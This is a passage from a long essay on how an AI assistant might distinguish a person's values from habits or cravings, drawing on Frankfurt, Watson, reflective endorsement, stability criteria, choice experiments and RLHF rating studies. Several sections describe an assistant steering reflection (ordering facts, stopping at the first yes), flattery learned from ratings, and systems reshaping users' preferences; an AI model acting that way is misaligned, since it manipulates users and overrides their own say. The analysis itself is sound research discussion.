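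An assistant following Watson would look for the reasons people give and defend when they are calm. Watson warns that a strong desire can temporarily distort a person's judgement, so the assistant should again give less weight to what they say during a craving. But upbringing can shape a calm judgement as much as a feeling of guilt, and Huck's calm judgement is that he should turn Jim in. In later work, according to Metapsychology's *Agency and Answerability*, Watson separates what people care about from what they endorse as a principle or an aim. Huck, for example, cares about Jim without endorsing what he does for him. An assistant looking only for endorsed principles would therefore miss some of what people care about.

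Bratman starts from the fact that people make plans, which let them coordinate what they do on different days. Some plans are general policies, including policies about which desires to count as reasons. For example, a person might decide to give no weight to the urge to check their phone when choosing how to spend an evening. Bratman thinks such policies can have the authority to represent a person's standpoint because they keep the person's life coherent over time, provided none of the person's other policies conflict with them. This answers Watson's question better than Frankfurt's first answer did, because it explains the policies' authority without appealing to rank.

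Here the assistant would look for policies, meaning decisions that the person keeps to and builds other plans on. A smoker who has decided to quit might book non-smoking rooms, tell friends, and return to the plan after a lapse. Such policies are easier to find evidence of than calm judgements, but a person can keep following one after the reason for it is gone. Someone may still refuse dessert out of habit years after their doctor stopped asking them to. People also care about many things without having a policy on them. Huck protects Jim, but afterwards his only policy is to do whatever seems handiest at the time.

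### What an assistant could observe

To learn about someone's second-order desires, an assistant would probably begin by asking, but Nadia and Paul show that "Do you want to quit?" establishes little. It would learn more by asking about particular evenings, with questions such as "If you wanted a cigarette tonight and I could make it hard to get one, would you want me to?" People may still give the answer they think they should, especially about anything they are ashamed of.

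Casual remarks are easier to collect but less reliable as evidence of second-order desires. Guests who say "I really shouldn't" as they take a second slice of cake are often just being polite, so an assistant that took them at their word would often deny them cake they want.

People also work on their desires directly. They see a therapist about their temper, or go to the opera hoping to start enjoying it. These efforts take time and money, so, like the commitment devices that some smokers and phone users adopt, they are better evidence of what people want to want than words are. But a smoker who buys nicotine patches may only be preparing for a long flight, and a student who is ashamed of their background might work hardest of all at acquiring new tastes.

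Success in quitting a drug can show what a person wants, but failure to quit is weak evidence. Heyman (2017) proposes that addicts pass Frankfurt's test for free will if they don't want to desire drugs and manage to stop craving them. He also reports that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years. An assistant observing someone during those years could easily conclude that they were content with the drug, when they wanted to stop and hadn't yet managed it.

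Economists have tried to infer preferences about preferences from choices. *Preference over preferences* models people who value the act of willingly giving up one thing for another, as well as the thing they get. For example, a diner might be happier with a salad after turning down cake than when salad is the only dish. This could be because they value being someone who chooses salad, but it could equally be because they enjoy having a choice or being seen to refuse. Silva-Leander (2024), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, builds on Sen's critique to relate choices to underlying preferences without assuming that people consistently maximise anything. Any such method must still assume something about how choices and preferences are connected, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to preferences of every order.

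Frankfurt's willing addict suggests more direct evidence, which is what people do when a desire fades. Suppose an illness takes away the tea drinker's taste for tea. If they switch to coffee and never mention it, they probably didn't care about wanting tea. If they keep trying a small cup every few days in the hope of enjoying it again, they probably did care, although they may only be checking whether they have recovered. Such occasions are rare, and an assistant shouldn't try to create one by making a desire fade.

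## Endorsement on reflection

On the criterion of *endorsement on reflection*, a tendency is a value if the person approves of it, or would approve of it, after thinking it through under stated conditions. The criterion can therefore apply to a habit even if the person has no second-order desire about it. It may also exclude second-order desires that people have merely absorbed, such as the ashamed man's wish that he weren't attracted to men, because people would have to approve of those desires on reflection too. Some AI developers appeal to the same standard in the rules they publish for their models.

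*Actual endorsement* is an answer the person has given to a question. *Hypothetical endorsement* is the answer they would give under better conditions, such as with more information or a clearer head. A tea drinker who says "tea's fine" while half asleep has actually endorsed tea. What they would say after a month of trying good coffee is hypothetical, and the assistant can only predict it. Actual answers can be hasty or ill-informed. Relying on hypothetical ones avoids that problem, but it lets an assistant overrule a person based on its prediction of what a wiser version of them would say.

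### What counts as better conditions

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant information available. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood might lose their dislike of dogs after enough reminders that most dogs are harmless.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) uses a better-informed version of a person as that person's adviser. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to want clear fluids instead. What the adviser would want *for the actual person* may differ from what it would want for itself. A fully informed Lonnie has no use for a phrasebook, but he would want the actual Lonnie to carry one.

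David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), treats valuing something as desiring to desire it, much as in Frankfurt's hierarchy. For Lewis, something is a value if we would desire to desire it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, that is, after imagining as vividly and thoroughly as we could what it would be like. Someone who longs for fame would have to imagine the loss of privacy as well as the applause.

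These tests can disagree about a smoker whose craving persists however much they learn. The craving passes Brandt's test because learning the facts doesn't remove it. Railton's adviser might want the smoker to quit, or to cut down first if quitting at once would probably fail. Lewis would ask whether the smoker wants to have the craving, and he notes that a thoughtful addict may desire his daze without valuing it. An assistant therefore has to choose a version of the criterion before applying it.

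### From reflection to value

The argument for the criterion, in any of these versions, runs roughly as follows:

1. A person could reach a standpoint from which they understood a tendency and its alternatives well enough to compare them.
2. Their verdict would not depend on the order or manner of their reflection.
3. The reasons they gave would be reasons they really have, and not excuses for what they already do.
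4. If a tendency mattered to them, they would recognise this while reflecting, even if it was hard to put into words.
5. A verdict reached this way has authority over what the person wants now.
6. Therefore, the tendencies a person would endorse are values, and the rest are defaults.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) deny that anyone could appreciate all the lives open to a person from a single standpoint (premise 1). Sobel gives the example of someone raised in an Amish community. Not knowing the alternatives is part of what that life is like for them, so an adviser who also knew city life firsthand could not experience it in the same way. Sobel considers letting the adviser live each life in turn, forgetting the earlier ones until the end. But then all the memories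 return to one person, whose character affects how each life looks in retrospect. Rosati argues that character shapes what people can appreciate, and that nobody could combine every character the task requires. This problem is serious for choosing a religion or a career, but much less so for choosing between tea and coffee, since anyone can drink each for a month.

The order and manner of reflection (premise 2) often affect the verdict. Someone deciding whether to keep visiting a difficult uncle may say yes if they start with childhood summers at his house, and no if they start with last Christmas. Vivid information can also mislead. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a person who kept vividly in mind what goes on inside their companions' stomachs might lose the wish to dine with anyone, though they would have no better reason to eat alone than before. A sensible repair is to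 count a verdict only if the person would reach it by every reasonable route, but this leaves tendencies like visiting the uncle unclassified, and someone has to decide which routes are reasonable.

People also invent reasons for their choices (premise 3). In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most participants didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. A tea drinker asked why they drink tea could likewise give a reason that played no part in it.

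The psychologist Fiery Cushman defends rationalization in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). He accepts that people make up the beliefs and desires that would have justified an action, and then adopt them. But instinct, habit and social norms also influence what people do, and these often contain useful information that reasoning can't reach directly. By asking what would make the action sensible, people turn some of that information into beliefs and desires they can reason with. Cushman likens this to applying inverse reinforcement learning to oneself. For example, a Tukanoan cook who wondered why she spends days preparing manioc might make up the reason that quickly cooked manioc is bad for people, and she would be right.

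Cushman's argument is most convincing when experience or tradition has shaped the behaviour by its results. It is weaker for habits that come from repetition alone. An office worker whose canteen served only tea may conclude that they love tea, although the habit is not evidence that they do. An assistant also risks counting the same evidence twice. If a person endorses tea because "I always drink it, so I must like it", their endorsement adds no evidence beyond the habit itself.

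The criterion also favours people who are good with words (premise 4). A barrister can defend almost any habit, while a carpenter may be unable to say why he won't let anyone else sharpen his chisels. Huckleberry Finn's loyalty to Jim would fail for the same reason, since all the reasons he can state are for turning Jim in. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found a related effect in *Introspecting about reasons can reduce post-choice satisfaction* (1993). Students who had to give reasons for liking or disliking some posters chose a humorous one over an art print more often than other students did, and they were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. A joke's appeal may be easier to explain than a painting's. An assistant can reduce this bias by letting people try the alternatives instead of asking them to justify themselves.

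Even a perfectly informed verdict might lack authority (premise 5). Rosati argues that so much information would change a person, perhaps into someone whose reactions they have no reason to accept. Sobel adds that the informed self might see ordinary life the way many people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the ordinary self would be better off dead. Railton's approach, which asks what the adviser wants for the actual person, helps with the phrasebook example but doesn't rule this out. These objections are strongest against a hypothetical self who is very different from the real one. They have less force against what an actual person says after learning some relevant facts and thinking for a week, which is also the only kind of endorsement anyone can observe.

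### Experiments on second thoughts

Researchers have tested what people do when they get a modest chance to reconsider. Much of this work concerns rules of rational choice, because experimenters can show participants exactly where two of their decisions conflict.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied six such rules with 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students. One rule, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, implies that someone who picks tea from tea, coffee and cocoa should still pick tea when the cocoa runs out. Participants first decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They then chose between lotteries that were likely to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each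 conflict between a rule they had accepted and their lottery choices. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. If so, an assistant should follow the rule and treat the pattern in the choices as a default.

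The experiment also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer C to A". Participants accepted these opposite rules only about 10% of the time, but when they broke one they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases. People who accept an absurd rule may be unusually confused, but the gap was similar among those who accepted both a rule and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 40% of cases and the opposite in 19%. So part of the 47% probably comes from participants' willingness to follow whatever rule they are shown.

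This readiness was more obvious in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested *independence*, the rule that if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery should not change their preference. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24%. The figures for the opposite rule were 31% and 22%, so we can't tell from the revisions which of the two is the respected principle. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores were almost evenly divided (27% against 30%). People who changed their choices to fit the rule also answered faster than those who dropped it (28 seconds against 41). Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that quick answers could show strong preferences,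 but they could equally show deference.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. Participants were reliably more likely to correct their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, the tea-and-cocoa rule and *transitivity*, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The lack of a reliable difference for the other four is partly due to limited data. For one of them, participants changed their choices in 79% of conflicts, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite for comparison. Bayle and colleagues then tested the tea-and-cocoa rule on 451 new participants. Those who had accepted and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for the opposite rule. The effect seems real, but it is much smaller than in the original laboratory study.

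People stand by some choices even after hearing an explicit argument against them. Suppose a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random. Option A pays $1 million whatever the ticket. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the other 89. A second choice is the same except that those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option. Under the *sure-thing principle*, the 89 tickets should not affect the decision, because in each choice they pay the same under A and B. A person should therefore choose A both times or B both times. Many people choose A the first time, for the certain million, and B the second.

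In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments about problems like this one, and many kept their original choices. The study was small and used no real money. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Participants read arguments for choosing the other way and then decided again, and violations of the axiom largely persisted.

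Someone who keeps choosing A and then B may understand the principle and reject it, perhaps because they don't want to draw ticket 1 knowing that they had given up a certain million. Or they may not have followed the argument. Bayle and colleagues suspect that rules about mixed lotteries are hard to grasp, so people can't see that they have broken them. The two explanations have opposite implications for an assistant, so it could ask the person to explain the argument in their own words before treating their answer as an endorsement.

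*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes these two ways of prompting reflection. In one, people endorse abstract rules and then see where their choices conflict with them. In the other, they hear arguments about the choices themselves. If the two methods led people to different conclusions about the same choice, that would be direct evidence against premise 2. The existing studies can't show whether this happens because they used different lotteries and payments.

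Tiredness also affects what people endorse. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where refusing a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule, and 65% the last time. If an assistant asked someone to review forty habits in one evening, they would probably endorse most of the later ones.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) use reflection to measure how much risk people want to take. They surveyed 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. The revised answers fitted almost all the rules of consistent choice better. The researchers regard these answers as a better guide to what people want, and a pension adviser could use them to decide how much to put into shares. But the answers became more consistent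 partly because pointing out inconsistencies invites people to remove them. Students could also give consistent answers while misjudging how they would feel after losing half their savings at sixty.

### A habit, a convention and a craving

Suppose a man started walking a longer route to the station when the council closed a footbridge, and never noticed that it reopened years ago. If the assistant tells him and he says "I'll take the bridge, then", the long route was a default. He may instead say that he likes walking by the canal. He could be making up an excuse, or, as Cushman's account allows, he could have come to enjoy the canal without putting it into words. Taking the bridge for a week would help him find out, and would give the assistant better evidence than further questions.

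A woman plans to take her husband's surname when they marry because everyone in her family has done so. If she imagined that everyone else had stopped, she would see whether she is only following convention. Reflection can also bring in other facts, such as that married women in Spain normally keep their own names, or that old English law merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's. She might still want to share a name with her children, or she might decide that she had only assumed she would change her name. The order of the facts could easily matter, since a conversation that began with legal history might end differently from one that began with her grandmother's wedding photographs.

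With a craving, it is unclear when the person should reflect. Suppose a man orders ice cream at ten every night and regrets it at breakfast. At breakfast he is calm but may not be able to imagine how good the ice cream is, and at ten he can't imagine the regret, so neither moment gives him the full acquaintance that Lewis's definition requires. The assistant could ask him at both times, each time reminding him what he said at the other. If he settles on ice cream at weekends both times, that is a better endorsement than either answer alone. If he never settles, the criterion yields no answer.

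### Aspirations in place of choices

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose something similar for AI systems in general. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI, but reward agreement and confidence when they rate its answers. Training on those ratings produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan want developers to aim for competence, with accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as a floor. Above that floor, customs could vary, and so could values on which people legitimately differ. They describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, so the endorsement is hypothetical and made on behalf of everyone.

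The hardest objection to answer is that the floor reflects the ideals of one culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be tested independently of anyone's preferences. Accuracy, for example, depends on the facts, and competence on results. They concede that choosing such tests is itself part of a tradition. They explain how to measure honesty, but not why it should take priority if people would, on reflection, prefer a kind lie.

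On that point they abandon endorsement. They contrast their floor with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. If idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, an AI following that proposal would deceive people, whereas their floor would still forbid it. They also cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Unlike a weakness for flattery, this is a considered conviction for many parents. The good grounds for an AI not to recommend hitting children come from evidence of harm, not from what those parents would endorse.

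The proposal also gives an assistant little help with one person's tendencies. Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its outcomes, and the user's goal would determine which outcomes count. If someone spends every evening on their phone, the assistant would still have to find out whether their goal is more sleep or more contact with friends.

### When an AI conducts the reflection

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps people reflect and learns a reward from the conversation. It shows the user examples of behaviour and requests a judgement with reasons. A language model then lists features that may explain the user's judgements, suggests others, and prompts the user to say whether they matter. The user can revise the earlier judgements. The system then presents an example whose judgement it can't predict confidently,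 and uses the whole conversation to judge new cases.

In the first study, 21 participants decided whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully towards others who owned parts of the orchard. They talked to the system for about 16 minutes and then labelled 50 scenarios. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the system scored 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In the second study, 9 participants judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

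These gains are encouraging but uncertain because so few people took part. In the car study, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's labels scored 79%, higher than the dialogue system, although that system was given only six examples. The dialogue system also ran on GPT-3.5, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

A bigger problem is that participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, when several had already changed their idea of respect in response to the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, but the system may have predicted people's judgements better partly because it had influenced them. A fairer test would also have participants label some scenarios before the dialogue, and would randomly vary the suggestions. If people who received different suggestions ended up with different ideas of respect,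 the system would be creating some of the values it appeared to find.

An assistant can steer reflection without saying anything false, by choosing which facts come first, summarising a hesitant answer as a firm one, or choosing when to stop. Suppose a person is as likely to approve of a habit as not each time the subject comes up. An assistant that asks up to four times and stops at the first yes will record an endorsement 94% of the time. A system that learned to seek approval might instead agree with whatever the user said first, so that no reflection takes place.

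Users who are inclined to agree make this easier. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 83% of participants accepted the tea-and-cocoa rule and 12% accepted its opposite. In the online experiment by Bayle and colleagues, the figures were 78% and 51%. If an assistant proposed sensible and absurd rules equally often, and users accepted them at these rates, 87% of the accepted rules would be sensible in the laboratory but only 60% online, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

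The assistant could decide in advance how many times to ask, and let the user correct its summary. For important matters, it could hold two conversations some weeks apart, one starting with the case for keeping the tendency and the other with the case for dropping it. If the user reached different conclusions, the assistant should tell them so and not report either one as what they really want.

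## Stability across contexts

A user who endorses a habit in March and rejects it in April may have no settled value for the assistant to find. The criterion of *stability* tests for this. If a tendency expresses a value, it should show up however the question is put, while a default should shift with the wording, the person's mood and the setting. Someone who avoids meat because they care about animals will avoid it at home, at weddings and when they are tired, but someone who always orders the first dish on the menu will eat something else if the restaurant changes the order. Unlike reflection, this test doesn't require people to explain themselves, so being articulate gives no advantage.

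A choice is stable across framings if the person makes it however the options are worded. It is stable across situations if they make it in different places, moods and company, and with more time to think. It is stable over time if they would make it again months or years later. One kind of stability doesn't guarantee another. A teenager may prefer loud concerts to quiet evenings in every mood and under every description, but prefer quiet evenings at fifty.

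Instability across framings looks most like error, because the options themselves haven't changed. *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) discusses a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. Another group saw the same certain option described as 400 deaths, and 22% took it. Nobody saw both versions, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other description.

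### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel formalized the idea of stability in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009). A person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if they never choose y when x is available, under any admissible condition. A condition is a feature of the choice situation, such as the wording or the time of day, that the analyst doesn't count as part of the options.

Suppose a diner at a regular lunch place meets the desserts in three ways:

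| How the diner meets the desserts | Fruit or cheese | Fruit or cake |
|---|---|---|
| Printed menu | fruit | fruit |
| Menu with calorie counts | fruit | fruit |
| Trolley at the table | fruit | cake |

The diner unambiguously chooses fruit over cheese, provided they also never take cheese when all three desserts are on offer. The choice between fruit and cake remains ambiguous, because they take fruit from either menu and cake from the trolley.

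Under weak assumptions, these rankings are never circular. Suppose the diner unambiguously chose fruit over cheese, cheese over cake, and cake over fruit. Offered all three, they could not take cheese while there was fruit, cake while there was cheese, or fruit while there was cake, so they could take nothing. Bernheim and Rangel describe their criterion as the most discerning one that never overrules a choice. An assistant that went further and ranked fruit above cake would treat the diner's choice at the trolley as a mistake.

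Because the criterion is so cautious, it often can't rank two options. It can't rank tea above coffee for the tea drinker if she has coffee even one morning in ten. Longer observation makes a ranking less likely. If a diner has a 95% chance of picking fruit over cake at each meal, the chance of picking fruit every time is about 36% over 20 meals and less than 1% over 100. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion can't settle every comparison and suggest refining it.

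A more tolerant rule could follow what the person chooses in most conditions, but the result would then depend on how the assistant divides up those conditions. The diner chooses fruit over cake in two of three conditions. If the assistant counts the trolley separately for good days, bad days and lunches with colleagues, the diner chooses cake in three of five. Majority preferences can also be circular. Suppose the diner ranks fruit above cake above cheese when rested, cake above cheese above fruit when tired, and cheese above fruit above cake when celebrating. The diner then prefers fruit to cake in two of the three moods, cake to cheese in two, and cheese to fruit in two. This is a well-known paradox of voting, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest applying the theory of collective choice to one person's conflicting choices.

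Another way to get more answers is to exclude the conditions in which the person chose badly. This is easy when a French visitor to London looks left, steps into the road and is hit by a bus from the right, because the choice doesn't show that the visitor wanted to be hit. The dessert trolley is harder. If the assistant excludes it as a temptation, the diner prefers fruit to cake. If it excludes the menus instead, because the diner can see and smell the desserts only at the trolley, the diner prefers cake to fruit. Both arguments are reasonable and use the same table, so the assistant needs a normative assumption to decide between them.

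### Four axioms

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev set out what an economist would have to assume to work out what is better for a person from what they choose. They state four axioms, which in plain words are:

- *Normative individualism*: an option can be better for a person than another only if they would choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if they would do so in every context.
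- *Choice context-independence*: the person chooses the same way in every context.
- *Normative context-independence*: what is better for the person is the same in every context.
- *Consumer sovereignty*: in each context, what is better for the person is whatever they would choose there.

Choice context-independence is a claim about how people behave, while the other axioms are about what is good for them. If it were true, normative individualism would imply the remaining two axioms. For example, a diner who chose fruit in every context would be better off with fruit in every context, and their choices would always match what was better for them.

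The actual diner takes cake from the trolley but orders fruit from the menu. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for them at the trolley and fruit is better with the menu. Normative context-independence implies that the same dessert is better in both settings. The two axioms therefore can't both hold for this diner. Normative individualism doesn't determine which dessert is better, because the diner chooses cake in one setting and fruit in the other.

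*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, a 2022 working paper by Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, calls this an impossibility result, though it claims only that a general strategy for finding people's true preferences might be impossible. The caution is sensible, since the contradiction follows almost directly from the definitions. An assistant can't remove this contradiction by collecting more data. Even with a complete record of what the diner would choose in every context, it would have to give up one of the axioms. Keeping normative context-independence means looking for one fixed set of preferences behind the choices, and economists dispute whether people have such an inner rational self.

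Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also think that context-dependent choices can be legitimate. In *The view from Manywhere* (2023), they describe a restaurant owner who moves a cake to the front of the buffet because customers tend to take whatever is at the front. A customer might think the cake's position matters, perhaps because they take it as the chef's recommendation. An economist would probably call the position irrelevant, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev see no reason why the economist's view should prevail.

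They would have people compare how a choice looks from different contexts, and consider an arrangement better if it makes people aware of more of the influences on their choices. An assistant could tell the diner that they order cake only when the trolley comes round. The diner might ask for the menu in future, or might answer that the trolley is why they like the restaurant. This respects the diner more than discounting the trolley's influence would, but awareness isn't always enough, since many smokers can name every cue that makes them light a cigarette and still light it.

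### Values that vary and cravings that don't

Many values call for different behaviour in different places. A judge can be formal in court and silly with her children without being undecided about how to behave. An assistant that averaged the two would be slightly too playful when drafting judgments and slightly too stiff when writing bedtime stories.

Amartya Sen's example of a modest guest shows how such a value can fail the test. The guest takes a slice of cake only if it isn't the largest on the plate. They choose the small slice over a medium one, but take the medium one if the host adds a large slice. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion therefore doesn't rank the small and medium slices, although the guest acted out of the same politeness both times.

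*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), a paper on the theory of choice, points out that redescribing the options usually removes this kind of inconsistency. A medium slice that is the largest on the plate and a medium slice that isn't become different options. But the same method would make almost anyone consistent. If cake from the trolley and cake from the menu are different options, the diner never changes their mind. By the same reasoning, the person who offers more for chocolates after seeing a high random number doesn't change their mind either.

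In an earlier paper, *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line between options and conditions in different places, and say their framework applies regardless. But its verdicts still depend on where the line is. To pass the guest's modesty and fail the random number, an assistant must already know that people care about politeness but not about random numbers.

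Values can also change over a lifetime without anyone making a mistake. A man who converts to Islam at forty may give up wine after twenty years of enjoying it. A consultant who never turned down a trip abroad may turn them all down once her daughter is born. An assistant that looked for stability over each person's whole record would keep ordering wine for him and booking flights for her. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research suggesting that shifts like these are a normal part of life. For example, adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and their peers' approval, while older people give more weight to close relationships.

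If the assistant counts only recent choices, it can't tell a conversion from a passing episode. Someone in a manic episode may give away their savings with as much conviction as a convert, and be horrified a month later. Waiting would help, but the assistant often has to act sooner. It can at least prefer help that is easy to undo, such as pausing the wine order without selling the cellar. A temporary change is not necessarily an error, either. If the widower eventually returns to dinner parties, he will still have been right to stay at home this year.

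Other tendencies are stable across contexts but unwanted. A smoker may smoke at home, at work and on holiday, in good moods and bad, for thirty years. If they never turn down a cigarette, they unambiguously choose smoking over not smoking, so the criterion ranks smoking as better for them. This doesn't apply to smokers who throw away packets or book non-smoking rooms, because they choose not to smoke in at least one condition. The criterion is therefore most likely to give the wrong result for smokers who hate smoking but no longer try to quit. Ordinary habits can be just as stable. The man who didn't know that his footbridge had reopened took the long way to the station in every mood and all weather.

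### Ratings with no attitude behind them

An unstable answer may also mean that the person had no view to express. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions again, many gave answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratings developers use to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often have the same problem. The paper proposes four checks on a rater's consistency: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing ratings of different items that involve the same value.

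The researchers applied the checks for repetition and rewording to two existing datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers. The same person had rated both items in 683 near-identical pairs, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

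In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as signs of problems such as careless reading, and only 1 as a genuine attitude that was still forming.

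These proportions apply only to cases that were already inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 pairs, which shows that non-attitudes occur in the data but not that they are common. To classify the cases, the researchers also had to judge whether an item gave people anything to have a preference about. A rater who finds cheerful greetings charming on some days and irritating on others would count as having no attitude.

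Constructed preferences may still reflect things people care about. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87, and later gave the same answer a 54. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Someone who values both fairness and frankness could give either score without being confused about their values.

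Discarding the least consistent raters would change the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Raters can also be consistent while answering a different question from the one asked, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect this and leave open whether filtering the ratings would produce better models.

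### When the assistant shapes the contexts

Stability is evidence of a value only if the contexts vary independently of the tester. An assistant often chooses the wording, timing and options of its questions. If it always asks a user about dessert by text message before lunch, the user may answer "fruit" every time but choose something else on seeing the dessert trolley. The assistant would then have recorded a stable preference that depnds on how and when it asked. It could avoid this by drawing the wording and time at random from a list the user has approved.

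Randomizing the wording doesn't help if the assistant has changed what the person wants. In the earlier model of habit, people enjoy a drink more the more often they have had it. An assistant that serves tea every day will eventually find that the person prefers tea in every mood and under every description. If it had served coffee every day, it would have found that the person preferred coffee just as consistently.

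Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that digital systems already influence people on a large scale. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed in their own. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Political polarisation is more closely related to people's values than the mood of their posts, which reveals little about what they value.

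Kanwal and Tran describe a formal model of the problem developed by Carroll and colleagues. Most models of decisions over time treat the reward as fixed, but in a *dynamic reward Markov decision process* the person's reward is part of the situation, so the system's actions can change it. Designers then have to decide which of the person's changing preferences the system should serve. According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual training methods build in different answers. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences people reveal in demonstrations, RLHF favours their judgements after interacting with the system, and recommender systems favour whatever engages them at the moment.

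Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that lets a system act only in ways at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in the model. This resembles unambiguous choice, with a person's possible preferences in place of framings, and it has the same weakness. Converting the lifelong tea drinker to coffee fails the rule because it is worse by their present preferences, even though they would come to enjoy coffee more than they ever enjoyed tea. Doing nothing always passes. Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend inaction. For an assistant that already makes the tea, it isn't clear what inaction would be, since serving the usual cup keeps the habit strong.

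Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so they propose limits on that influence. One limit caps how dissatisfied people may be with the path their life has taken, judged by the preferences they end up with. On its own, this limit would favour an assistant that made its users approve of whatever it had done. Kanwal and Tran therefore add others, including limits on manipulation and on how far a system may shift what people want. Somebody still has to decide how strict the limits should be, and they offer their framework as a starting point for that.

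An assistant could also use evidence it hasn't influenced, such as what the person chose before they began using it, but such records go out of date. The assistant didn't influence the consultant's travel choices from before her daughter was born, but relying on them would lead it to book flights she no longer wants to take.

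## The person's own say

An assistant that can't rely on the consultant's old travel records could ask her whether she still wants to travel. There are two reasons to listen to her answer. People's statements are good *evidence* of what they value, and people also have *authority* over their own lives, so an assistant should act on what they say even when they are mistaken.

Suppose a woman irons her bed sheets every Sunday night. Her assistant has heard her grumble about it for two years and noticed that she never misses it on holiday. It estimates an 80% chance that she would happily give up ironing after a month without it, and offers to send the sheets to a laundry. She says she wants to keep ironing them. Suppose she would give this answer 90% of the time if ironing matters to her, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Her answer then lowers the estimate only to 69%.

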